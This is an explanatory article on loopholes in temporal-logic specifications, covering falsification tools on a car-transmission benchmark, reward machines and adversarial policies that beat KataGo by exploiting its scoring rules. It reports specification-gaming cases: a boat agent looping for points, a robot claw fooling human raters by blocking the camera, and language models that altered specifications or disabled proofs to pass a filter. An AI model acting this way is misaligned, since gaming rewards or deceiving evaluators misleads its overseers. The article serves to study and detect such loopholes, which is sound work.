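# Which temporal-logic loopholes falsification, lasso search and adversarial policies can detect

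## What a temporal-logic loophole is and what counts as detecting one

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. Engineers use it to write requirements for hardware, protocols, vehicles and robots in a form that a program can check. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, use it to write objectives. Each requirement has exactly one formal meaning, which can differ from what its author intended. A loophole is a difference between the two that lets unwanted behaviour pass the check.

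Most automatic tools for finding failures search for violations of the written requirement. Behaviour that uses a loophole either satisfies that requirement or violates it in a way that no test runs long enough to show, so a faster search alone does not help detect it.

Take a courier robot in an office building. Someone presses a button, and the robot collects a parcel and carries it to the addressee. The robot's owner writes two requirements:

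- G(request → F delivered)
- G(¬collision)

In words: whenever there is a request, a delivery follows at some point; and there is never a collision.

### Traces, labels and operators

Request, delivered and collision are propositions, statements that are true or false at each step. The robot's own data consist of positions, wheel speeds and camera images, so a labelling function maps each step of the run to a label, the set of propositions true at that step. If someone presses the button just as the robot bumps into a chair, the label is {request, collision}. The sequence of labels over a run is its trace. (If a formula refers to raw states or signals, "trace" can also mean the sequence of those.) Any test yields a finite trace, but linear temporal logic (LTL), one of the most common of these languages, assigns truth or falsehood to infinite traces.

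Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the usual definitions. A bare proposition is true of a trace if the first label contains it. The operators build on that:

- X a ("next") is true if a is true of the trace that remains after dropping the first step. G(collision → X stationary) means that the courier stands still in the step after any collision.
- a U b ("until") is true if b is true at some step and a is true at every step before it. With ¬moving U loaded, the courier stands still until it has a parcel. This "until" is a strong one: a courier that stands still forever and never gets a parcel violates the formula.
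- F b ("eventually") is short for true U b: b holds now or at some later step.
- G a ("always") is short for ¬F¬a: at no step does a fail.

Nesting them gives the courier's first requirement. Whenever a step's label contains request, the label of that step or a later one must contain delivered. The formula sets no deadline. Other temporal logics, such as signal temporal logic, which is often used to test vehicles and control systems, attach time intervals to the operators. F[0,10] delivered means that a delivery happens within the next ten time units. If the unit is a minute, G(request → F[0,10] delivered) gives the courier ten minutes to deliver after each request.

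Reinforcement learning needs a reward, whereas logic gives a truth value. A reward machine is one way to turn a logical condition into a reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite-state machine that runs alongside the agent. At each step the machine reads the label, moves to a state that depends on the label and its current state, and, in the simple version, outputs a number as the reward. In the paper's example, which resembles the courier's task, an agent moves through a grid of offices. The machine stays in its first state until the agent reaches the coffee and in its second until the agent reaches the office, then gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the agent steps on a decoration along the way, the machine stops and gives 0. A reward that depends only on the robot's position cannot distinguish reaching the addressee's door with the parcel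 from reaching it without, but a machine that records whether the parcel is on board can give 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The reward machine takes only labels as input, so its rewards are only as reliable as the labelling function. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) includes the assumption that labels are correct in its formal background, where it defines a "perfect" labelling function. Some transitions also end the run, so an agent that can trigger them has some control over when evaluation stops.

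### Safety, liveness, bad prefixes and lassos

A requirement is a safety property if every violation of it can be recognized from a finite initial part of the run. The courier's rule against collisions is an example. If the robot hits a chair at step 40, the trace up to that step is enough to show a violation, because nothing later can undo the collision. That trace is a bad prefix, which means no continuation of it can satisfy the property.

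A liveness property is a requirement that any finite prefix of a trace can be extended to satisfy. G(request → F delivered) is an example. Even if twenty requests are open and the courier has sat on its dock for a month, the infinite trace satisfies the formula if a delivery occurs at the next step and another follows each later request. The formula therefore has no bad prefixes, so no finite test can refute it.

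An infinite run can refute the requirement that every request is eventually followed by a delivery. A lasso describes such a run finitely, as a stem followed by a loop that repeats forever. For example, a request comes in, the courier leaves its dock (the stem), and then it drives round the third-floor corridor without end (the loop). No label in the loop contains delivered, so the request stays open forever. Forge's *Liveness and Lassos*, a tutorial for a modelling language, describes liveness checking in a finite-state system as the search for a bad cycle. In its example, a process should always eventually get access to a shared resource, and beginners mistakenly look only for runs in which the process never gets access at all. The process may get access once, early on, and starve from then on, so the test has to apply to the loop. Likewise, the courier may have delivered fifty parcels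 before it starts circling the corridor.

With a deadline, the delivery requirement becomes a safety property, G(request → F[0,10] delivered), because a request followed by ten full minutes without a delivery is a bad prefix. Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness. Joining the courier's two formulas with "and" gives a requirement that is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, since some violations show up in a finite prefix and others never do. Amjad and colleagues re-prove Alpern and Schneider's classic theorem that every property of infinite traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

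The literature uses the term "safety" more loosely than this. *Falsification of LTL Safety Properties in Hybrid Systems* (Plaku et al., 2012) lists among its safety properties a rule that a robotic car, after inspecting a contaminated area, should go immediately to a decontamination station and then eventually to one of two base stations. The "immediately" part is safety in the strict sense, but the "eventually" part is not, because a car still on its way to a base station has not violated it.

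### The specification and the intent

Write φ for the specification, the formula or reward machine that the system is judged by, and ψ for the intent, the set of behaviours that the author of φ would accept. Nobody need have written ψ down. Each trace of the courier then falls into one of four classes:

| | The author accepts the behaviour (inside ψ) | The author rejects it (outside ψ) |
|---|---|---|
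| The trace satisfies φ | One request, one parcel, six minutes | Ten people press the button, one parcel arrives, and no further request comes |
| The trace violates φ | The sender cancels, and the courier goes home without delivering | The courier hits a chair |

The top right cell holds the loopholes, so a search for them looks for traces of φ ∧ ¬ψ, which satisfy the written specification φ but violate the intended one, ψ. For example, G(request → F delivered) does not count deliveries, so a single delivery after ten requests satisfies the formula for all ten. The bottom left cell holds the opposite mistake, a specification that is too strict, and the bottom right cell holds ordinary failures.

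The same mismatch has long been known in reinforcement learning, usually as specification gaming or reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour, including many where an agent satisfied the task as defined but not as intended. In one well-known case, researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Its boat caught fire and rammed others, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or the lagoon had been absent. So whether a loophole matters depends on the environment as well as on φ,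 because some controller has to be able to produce the unwanted trace there.

A loophole can also lie in the testing rather than in the formula. The courier that drives round the third floor forever violates φ, but it passes every test because every log ends with a request that the next step might still fulfil.

Five kinds of loophole recur, and the courier can exhibit all of them. In deferral, it answers Monday's request three years later, which satisfies an unbounded F, or postpones the delivery forever, which violates it. In vacuity, the button has a broken wire, so request is never true and the implication holds at every step whatever the courier does. In safety by inaction, the courier avoids collisions by never leaving its dock, or it parks in front of the button so that nobody can press it and no duty to deliver arises. In truncation, the courier drains its battery five minutes after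 a request, the run ends, and the test software reports "no violation found" although the request is still open. In a labelling exploit, a scanner at the addressee's door sets the label delivered, and the courier holds the parcel up to the scanner and then drives away with it.

These cases differ in whether they satisfy the formula. The vacuous trace and the three-years-late trace both satisfy the delivery requirement. The courier on its dock satisfies the collision rule but breaks the delivery requirement once anyone presses the button. A truncated run leaves the delivery requirement undecided, so any verdict on it is provisional. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) describes a logic that labels such verdicts "presumptive", meaning they are valid only if execution stops at that point. In the scanner trick, the labels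 satisfy the formula even though what happens in the building does not.

### Why a search for violations needs an oracle

Falsification is search by simulation for an input or initial state that makes a system violate its specification. In a survey of such methods, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification, so the search can return only violations. A typical tool simulates a run, computes its robustness (a number saying by how much the trace satisfies or violates the formula), and picks the next input to lower that number. If it simulates the afternoon with ten requests and one parcel, the formula is true of that trace, so the tool records a pass and tries something else. The owner would want to know about this behaviour, but nothing the tool was given marks the run as bad.

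Model checkers, which examine every run of a model rather than a sample, have the same problem. Kupferman (2006) observes in *Sanity checks in formal verification* that these tools can support a negative answer with a counterexample, but most provide no further information with a positive one. An error in the specification can therefore go unnoticed indefinitely when the answer is positive.

If ψ were available as a formula, a falsifier could run unchanged on the implication φ → ψ, whose violations are exactly the traces where φ is true and ψ is false. But an author who could write ψ out in full would have used it as the specification. The search therefore needs an oracle, which is some way to determine that a behaviour it found is unwanted.

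The most common oracle is a person looking at the result. People could see without a formula that the boat in the lagoon was not racing. But people are slow, and a policy under training can learn to fool them. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which a robot claw was trained to grasp objects, with human judgements of video clips as the reward. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed that case by adding visual cues for depth.

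A second statement of the intent, independent of the first, can also serve. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this for programming tasks whose tests may conflict with the task. It represents the intent separately from the tests and checks whether any program could satisfy both. In the notation above, it checks whether φ ∧ ψ is empty, while a loophole search looks for something inside φ ∧ ¬ψ. Both require ψ to be written down separately from φ. In a laboratory, researchers can also deliberately build in a gap between the specification and the intent. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this in a toy environment where the proxy reward differs from the true objective, so it can measure exactly how much a remedy closes the gap. However, studying a planted gap reveals little about how to find one that nobody suspects.

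Most oracles cover only part of ψ. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training language models to write programs with machine-checked proofs, makes the same distinction between the specification as given and as intended. Its automatic filter caught models that altered the specification or switched off the proof, but it could not catch specifications that were too weak to begin with. Only manual inspection of the outputs revealed those.

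Partial oracles are still useful, because one condition that every acceptable run meets is enough to expose some loopholes. The courier's owner might require that any passing test include at least one request, that the robot leave its dock within an hour of a request, or that the number of parcels match the number of requests. The first condition would expose the broken wire, but none would expose the scanner trick if the check relies on the same scanner.

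### Searching over inputs and searching over controllers

The phrase "adversarial testing" covers two searches that are easy to confuse because both may run in a simulator and use reinforcement learning. The first fixes the controller and varies the inputs and the environment, looking for a crowd, a wet floor or a pattern of button presses that makes a given courier violate φ. The second fixes the specification and varies the controller, looking for a courier that satisfies the given formulas but does something its owner would reject.

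A hit in the input search is a fault in a particular courier, while a hit in the controller search is a fault in the requirement, and the courier that exhibits it may be unlike any that anyone plans to deploy. The two searches can also disagree. A well-built courier can pass every input that a falsifier tries even though its specification has many loopholes, because this courier does not use them, but a later version trained harder on the same specification may start to use them.

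The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, treats the controller search as an open problem. It separates verification (does the system meet its specification?) from validation (does the specification meet the need?), and lists scalable methods for discovering specification loopholes as a research topic under validation. It notes that red-teaming usually means attacking a finished system, and proposes similar attacks on the specification itself. It offers no evidence that any particular method works.

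Falsification ordinarily searches over inputs. Lasso search usually holds the system fixed too, and looks among its runs for one that goes wrong forever. But if the model leaves the courier's decisions open, each lasso represents something that some courier could do. Adversarial policies, which are trained by reinforcement learning to make another system fail or to exploit an objective, can search over either environments or controllers. A policy that steers simulated pedestrians into the courier's path is searching over environments. A policy that drives the courier itself, trained only on rewards from the reward machine, is searching over controllers. Someone still has to notice when that courier is not delivering the post.

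## A car transmission under test: how falsification tools search

Researchers often compare falsification tools on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car is a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify or test hybrid systems. A hybrid system combines quantities that change smoothly, such as a car's speed, with others that jump, such as its gear. The model is small enough to show the whole method. In the 2026 competition, random testing never found a violation of one of its requirements, a speed limit, but found violations of another, a rule about gear changes, in every trial.

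### The car, its pedals and its requirements

The model runs in Simulink, a program for building simulations out of block diagrams. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list its two inputs, throttle (0 to 100) and brake (0 to 325). A controller selects one of four gears, and the simulation outputs the speed, the engine speed and the gear. Two of the model's ten requirements, both in signal temporal logic, are enough to explain the method:

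- AT1: G[0,20](speed < 120)
- AT5_4: G[0,30]((¬g4 ∧ ○g4) → ○G[0,2.5] g4)

AT1 is a speed limit for the first 20 seconds. AT5_4 requires the transmission to stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after each shift into it. In the formula, g4 means "the car is in fourth gear", and ○ is short for F[0.001,0.1], "within the next tenth of a second".

A driver can move two pedals in infinitely many ways, so a tool first has to parameterize the inputs, which means describing them with a short list of numbers. In instance 1 of the competition, participants choose their own parameterization. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses seven throttle values and three brake values, evenly spaced over 50 seconds with a smooth curve through each set, so each candidate input is a list of ten numbers. In instance 2, the organizers require both pedals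 to hold constant positions, with jumps allowed at most every five seconds. In both instances, a tool can only find violations caused by inputs that its parameterization can describe.

### Robustness: how close a run came to a violation

A plain verdict is the same for a car that reached 60 and a car that reached 119, since both satisfy AT1. Robustness distinguishes them. A tool computes it from the trace by rules that follow the structure of the formula:

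| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| speed < 120 | 120 − speed at time t |
| ¬a | minus the robustness of a |
| a ∧ b | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| a ∨ b | the larger of the two |
| a → b | the same as for ¬a ∨ b |
| G[0,20] a | the smallest robustness of a between t and t + 20 |
| F[0,20] a | the largest robustness of a between t and t + 20 |

"And" and "always" take the minimum robustness because one failure is enough to break them, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough to satisfy them. Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020), in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, give these rules formally, along with the property that makes them useful: positive robustness implies that the trace satisfies the formula, negative robustness implies that the trace violates it, and zero robustness implies neither.

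Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report a run that shows the calculation for AT1. The car starts at rest, reaches 82.5 after 8.3 seconds, and reaches 119.6 after 20 seconds, its highest speed in the window. At these three moments the margins for "speed < 120" are 120, 37.5 and 0.4. G takes the smallest margin, so the robustness of the run is 0.4. The car goes above 120 shortly after the window closes, when AT1 no longer applies.

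On the same trace, F[0,20](speed > 100) has the margins −100, −17.5 and 19.6. F takes the largest, so the formula's robustness is 19.6 and the run satisfies it comfortably. If a requirement joined the two formulas with "and", its robustness would be the smaller of their two values, 0.4.

In that run the driver held full throttle at the first three control points and none at the later ones, so the throttle curve was falling before the 20 seconds were up. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2 within the window, so the robustness drops to −0.2 and the tool has found a counterexample.

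### The search loop

Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, describe the loop as it runs in Breach, one of the standard tools. In outline:

1. Pick values for the control points, usually at random to begin with.
2. Simulate the car with the resulting pedal signals.
3. Compute the robustness of the trace.
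4. If it is negative, stop and return the input. If not, hand the value to an optimizer, which proposes new control points, and go back to step 2.

The optimizer treats the simulator as a black box, and the minima and maxima in the robustness rules create sharp corners, so most tools use methods that need no derivatives. Simulated annealing moves from one candidate to a neighbouring one and sometimes accepts a worse value to escape a local optimum. CMA-ES samples a group of candidates and shifts its sampling distribution towards the better ones. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the values seen so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. Simulation usually takes far longer than the rest of the loop, so researchers compare tools by the number of simulations they need. A search that finds no violation does not show that the car is correct.

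A falsifier may find a violation that is useless because the input is unrealistic. The competition, for example, allows full throttle and full brake at the same time, which a sensible driver would avoid. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a constraint on the inputs, such as never pressing both pedals at once, and run the falsifier on "constraint → requirement", which only an input that respects the constraint can violate. The constraint serves as a small partial oracle. A second version first reduces the violation of the constraint and turns to the requirement only when the constraint holds. A third skips the simulation for inputs that break the constraint. On 17 requirements across three models, no version was always best, but the two that put the constraint first did somewhat better on average.

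### Reinforcement learning as a falsifier

In the basic loop, the optimizer chooses the whole pedal signal before the simulation starts and receives one number after the simulation ends. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018) replaces the optimizer with an agent that acts during the run. At regular intervals, the agent observes the car's speed, engine speed and gear, sets the two pedals for the next interval, and receives a reward. If a run ends without a violation, the car starts again from rest and the agent keeps what it has learned.

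The method applies to requirements of the form Gφ, where φ is a condition that must hold at every moment. The reward at each step is e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the current robustness of φ. For a speed limit of 120, in the formula's units, the reward is −0.63 at a speed of 119, 0 at 120 and 1.72 at 121. The agent maximizes the sum of these rewards. Because the exponential rises steeply, the moments with the lowest robustness dominate the sum, so the sum roughly approximates the minimum over time, which is the robustness of Gφ. But the same steepness keeps the reward almost exactly −1 at any speed below 110, so the agent gets little guidance until it is near the limit. If φ refers to the future, for instance to the gear over the next second, the reward is delayed until the trace is long enough to evaluate φ.

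Akazaki and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on nine requirements for the transmission, running each search 20 times with at most 200 simulations per run. On a plain speed limit, the better learner found a violation in every search, after a median of 63 simulations, while simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method (another optimizer) found none. On a requirement about first gear, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 85 percent of searches, against 75 and 10 percent for the two learners. They attribute this to the discrete values of the gear signal, and add that the weaker learner tended to choose extreme pedal positions, which do not violate that requirement. They report each method's results at the interval length that suited it best, so the figures are favourable to every method.

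CRLFal, a tool by Gon, Kundu and Ray that entered the competition in 2026, keeps the agent but changes the reward. One neural network sets the pedals and a second estimates how much reward will follow. At each step, a monitor uses the run so far to compute how much the car's current behaviour contributes to a violation.

*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, a 2023 paper, introduced this kind of monitor because ordinary robustness hides information during a run. Suppose the car touches 119 in the tenth second, slows to 60 and then speeds up to 115. The lowest margin so far stays at 1 unless the car goes above 119. A causation monitor evaluates each instant separately, showing whether the signal at that instant helps cause a violation and, if not, how far it is from doing so. In the example, that distance is 60 when the car is at 60 and 5 when it is at 115.

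For a plain speed limit, the reward used by Akazaki and colleagues already depends on the current margin, so causation adds little. It should help more with nested requirements such as AT5_4, where the outcome depends on the seconds just after a shift into fourth gear and not on a long stretch in third.

*Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses causation, but to reward a controller for satisfying a requirement rather than to find violations. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues) applies falsification to road traffic, searching for manoeuvres that make other vehicles crash.

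### Language models as falsifiers

Unlike these optimizers, a language model starts with the knowledge that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster, and two tools from 2026 use one in place of the optimizer. GLLMPro, a competition entry, gives GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier attempts. The model returns up to eight candidate inputs at a time. The tool discards malformed and repeated candidates before simulating the rest, and only the simulated ones count towards its budget.

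LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, prompts a language model for one candidate at a time. It also shows the model how the outputs changed during earlier runs and when each run came closest to a violation. For AT1, an open-weight model found a counterexample on its first attempt, after generating the reasoning "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

In an ablation with numbered inputs and bare scores, the small model GPT-5-nano needed an average of 25.2 simulations to break AT1 and failed in one of ten trials. When the prompt contained the formula and the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it needed an average of 1.4 and never failed. The benchmark has been public for more than a decade, so some of the improvement may come from recall rather than reasoning about cars.

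Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared their tool, running on GPT-5-mini, with the 2025 competition results on 21 requirements under instance 1. With a cap of 100 simulations, it came first or tied for first on 14. It never falsified AT5_4 or the corresponding requirement for first gear. The tool needs fewer simulations, but each round on the transmission model took 82 seconds on average, so the method is useful mainly where a simulation is itself slow or expensive.

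### What the tools achieved in 2026

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's basic design, which stayed the same in 2026. Participants run their own tools on their own machines and submit the inputs they found, which an organizer then replays. In 2026 each tool had ten trials per requirement, because most of the searches involve chance, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organizer independently checked whether the inputs stayed within the permitted ranges, whether they violated the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agreed with the verdict. The organizer did not check the number of simulations, which participants report themselves.

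In one case, the check rejected inputs because the throttle was at exactly 61.2, a forbidden value. The true value was slightly lower, but the file format had rounded it up. The check also failed to confirm some results from a tool that discretizes its signals.

The following table shows the 2026 results for instance 2. The means count only successful trials.

| Tool | How it searches | AT1: successes (mean simulations) | AT5_4: successes (mean simulations) |
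|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | No guidance | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (47.9) |
| ARIsTEO | Searches a fast approximation of the model, then checks on the real one | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (31.4) |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing, with hints written by an engineer | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (119.0) |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimization | 5 of 10 (1,131.7) | 10 of 10 (37.4) |
| ForeSee | Tree search over parts of the formula, with CMA-ES | 8 of 10 (472.6) | 10 of 10 (40.4) |
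| Part-X | Divides the input space and models each part | 10 of 10 (30.5) | 10 of 10 (85.0) |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning with a causation reward | 10 of 10 (30.7) | 10 of 10 (23.3) |
| GLLMPro | Language model | 10 of 10 (1) | 10 of 10 (161) |

The tools were allowed different numbers of simulations. CRLFal had only 100 per trial, far below the cap, so its ten successes on AT1 are a stronger result than they appear in the column. Part-X could use up to 2,000, and ConBO-LS had 1,500 to share among all of a model's requirements. CRLFal ran only on instance 2. Its figures under instance 1 are copies of those results, so they don't show how it handles freely chosen input signals.

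The tools' results differed clearly on AT1. Random testing found no violations in 15,000 simulations over ten trials. Even full throttle from start to finish takes the car only to 120.2, so nearly every input that breaks the limit keeps the throttle close to its maximum for the whole 20 seconds. Part-X, which also estimates how much of the input space violates a requirement, puts that share at no more than 0.06 percent. CRLFal needed an average of 31 simulations, a real improvement over random testing. ATheNA failed in all ten trials, even though the engineer's hints directed its search toward more throttle and less brake.

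The case for guidance is much weaker on AT5_4, where roughly one random input in 48 causes a violation. With ten trials, the average for random testing has a standard error of about 15 simulations, so the results of ARIsTEO, ConBO-LS and ForeSee are hard to distinguish from random testing's. ATheNA and GLLMPro did worse than random testing. CRLFal has the lowest average, but it did not beat random testing on every gear rule. It needed fewer simulations for the second-gear rule (13 against 74), but more for the first-gear rule (41 against 21) and the third-gear rule (13 against 1.5).

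FReaK, the strongest tool of 2025, is missing from the table because it did not enter in 2026. It learns a linear approximation of the car and solves for the input with the lowest predicted robustness. In the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, it was the best 2025 entry on 20 of the 21 requirements under instance 1, averaging 4.8 simulations on AT1 and 2.4 on AT5_4. Khandait and colleagues name no winner for 2026 and advise engineers to choose a tool based on their own needs.

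### When robustness misleads the search

The gear rules are hard for optimizers to falsify because robustness stays the same across many different runs. Suppose a tool writes "fourth gear" as gear > 3.5. The margin is then 0.5 in fourth gear, −0.5 in third and −1.5 in second, with no values in between. Under AT5_4, robustness is 0.5 for a car that gets as far as third gear and never shifts up, for one that holds fourth for 20 seconds, and for one that drops out of fourth after 2.6 seconds, a tenth of a second short of a violation. It jumps to −0.5 only when a car drops out too early, so the optimizer gets no signal that the third car is closest. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues observed such plateaus, at levels such as 0.5, and attribute their failures on AT5_4 to them. Random testing is unaffected because it doesn't use robustness.

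Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, found that CMA-ES almost always stops immediately on a similar requirement that mentions the gear, because neighbouring inputs all have the same robustness. Their own method does not use robustness. It keeps a library of past runs, picks a random target among possible outputs, takes the run closest to it and varies that run's input slightly. Runs in thinly explored regions are closest to more targets, so the search spreads into new behaviour. Because the method does not use the formula, its library also contains varied runs that satisfy the requirement, which a person could inspect for unwanted behaviour.

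Robustness can also be misleading when a formula combines signals of different sizes. Engine speed runs into the thousands of revolutions per minute, while the car's speed stays around a hundred. Suppose a requirement joins two limits with "and", one on engine speed with a margin of 800 and one on the car's speed with a margin of 20. The robustness of the whole requirement is the smaller margin, 20. If the next input cuts the engine margin from 800 to 300, the search is closer to violating the engine limit, but the robustness is still 20. This is known as the scale problem.

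Ernst and Fejlek first tested the transmission against a requirement that the engine must not reach 4,770 revolutions per minute and then fall to 1,000 or below within a second. CMA-ES found a violation in 12 of 50 runs, each with 2,500 simulations. They then used "and" to add a second condition about the car's speed. Every input that broke the old requirement also broke the new one, yet CMA-ES now found no violation in any of the 50 runs.

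ForeSee avoids the comparison by selecting one path through the formula, computing numerical robustness only along that path, and treating the remaining parts as true or false. It uses a tree search to choose which path to try. Eddeland and colleagues tested an additive rule against the usual minimum and found that the better choice depends on both the model and the requirement.

Logically equivalent ways of writing a requirement can have different robustness. For example, an engineer can write "if a then b, otherwise c" as (a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ c) or as (a → b) ∧ (¬a → c). If a has a robustness of 1 and b and c each have 5, the first version has a robustness of 1 and the second has 5. Both versions give the same verdict, but they guide the optimizer differently.

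### Why these results do not cover an open-ended "eventually"

Every tool in the table counts a run that satisfies a requirement through a loophole as a pass, and the run's robustness can be high. Another requirement for the transmission, AT6a, requires the car to stay below 35 for the first four seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. Any run in which the engine reaches 4,000 passes vacuously with a robustness of at least 1,000, and this high value steers the search away from such runs.

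Falsification tools miss deferral for a different reason. Every requirement in the competition has time bounds, including those that contain an "eventually". CC4, for example, applies to a line of five cars. It requires that, at every moment of the first 65 seconds, the last two cars begin a five-second stretch at a distance of at least 8 within the next 30 seconds. The latest such stretch ends at second 100, when the simulation also ends, so a full run always shows whether the requirement was met. With bounds like these, every violation has a bad prefix that the tool can find.

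Akazaki and colleagues include the same restriction in their definition. Their method accepts Gφ only if a finite stretch of the run is enough to decide φ at each moment. This excludes the courier's rule G(request → F delivered), because the rule sets no deadline.

A tool could still compute a robustness value for the courier's rule. The definition that Zhang and colleagues use evaluates "eventually" over the recorded part of the run. If the recording stops while a request is open, the maximum covers only moments without a delivery, so the robustness is negative. The tool would then report a counterexample even if the courier would have delivered the parcel a second later. CRLFal's 31 simulations on AT1 and the language model's single simulation are therefore not evidence that these tools can detect a courier that postpones its deliveries forever.

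## Go programs and program verifiers: policies trained to exploit a formal objective

A falsifier counts a high-scoring run as a pass and doesn't examine it further. To find loopholes, a tester can instead train a policy to score as high as possible on the formal objective, then look at how it got the score. If the requirement allows a simpler behaviour than its author intended, training tends to produce it, because it earns the same reward and is usually easier to learn.

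The policy can be either an adversary that plays against a fixed system, the victim, or a new learner trained on the specification's own reward. When an adversary wins, someone has to work out whether the fault lies in the victim or in the rule that decides who won. A new learner has no victim, so a high score for unwanted behaviour points to a fault in the specification or in the code that computes the reward.

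There is a well-documented example of each, one from the game of Go and one from program verification. Neither uses temporal logic.

### A Go program that passes too early

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture if play continued, and remove them before counting. Computer programs are often scored under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which require no such agreement. Players get a point for each of their stones and for each empty point in an area that only their own stones border. Dead stones stay on the board under these rules, so a single one can prevent the opponent from scoring the empty points in a large area.

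In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, under a modified version of these rules. The modified rules remove stray enemy stones before the count, but only if the stones around them would survive any number of enemy moves in a row.

The adversary started from random weights and trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's own move probabilities to predict the replies. Because an untrained adversary would lose almost every game against KataGo, training began against an older version and switched to a newer one whenever the adversary won more than half its games.

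The resulting policy plays Go badly. It claims one corner and leaves stray stones in the areas that KataGo surrounds. KataGo and the adversary then both pass, which ends the game. A human would remove the stray stones and declare KataGo the clear winner. Under the formal scoring rules, the adversary wins because it scores points for its corner, while KataGo scores none for the empty areas that still contain enemy stones.

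Against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5 percent and its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, although it was one move away from losing by 86 points.

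Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. Normally it looks ahead before each move, and the positions it examines are called visits. At 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15 percent of games, or 88 percent if it simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits, the better variant won only 8 percent, and the trick stopped working at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits, so the pass trick never beat a superhuman player. A later adversary with a different strategy achieved the win rate of over 97 percent reported in their abstract.

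### A fault in the player or in the rule?

Some Go players objected that the trick exploits the scoring. The forum post *Potential rank inflation on OGS* complained that counting starts about 150 moves into the game, when nobody can count the territory correctly. Others suspected that KataGo had learned human etiquette, because two human players would have considered the game over and KataGo the winner.

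Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it was trained on and configured to use. The network receives the current rules as an input. Its training mixed many rule sets, and the one KataGo lost under was at least as common as any other, although KataGo's creator put its share at no more than 20 percent. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass as a human would.

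The reply shows that KataGo blundered, because a program playing to win under these rules should have kept playing, but it doesn't show that the rules match what Go players mean by winning. Let φ be "the adversary wins the formal count" and ψ be "a human referee would award the adversary the game". The adversary's wins satisfy φ ∧ ¬ψ, so they are loopholes as well as blunders by KataGo. Training used only φ, and it took people who know Go to see that the result was absurd.

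In the online discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, one commenter pointed out that the original and modified Tromp-Taylor rules lead to identical play and scores except in decisions about passing. Someone comparing the two versions on ordinary games could easily miss such a small difference.

Wang and colleagues also had amateurs play the adversary, a check that requires no judgement about positions, and the amateurs won. KataGo would easily beat these amateurs, so a policy that beats KataGo but loses to them must be exploiting a specific weakness. This check is a useful partial oracle, but it cannot distinguish a weakness in KataGo's play from one in the rules.

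Wang and colleagues also won games without training, using a few simple scripts that passed whenever passing would win. A script that otherwise played random moves near the edge won 45 percent of its games as White against the strongest network without search, mostly because of the bonus White gets for moving second. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to a script that otherwise played random moves anywhere on the board.

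### What happened after the patch

To confirm that passing was the cause, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside completely safe territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

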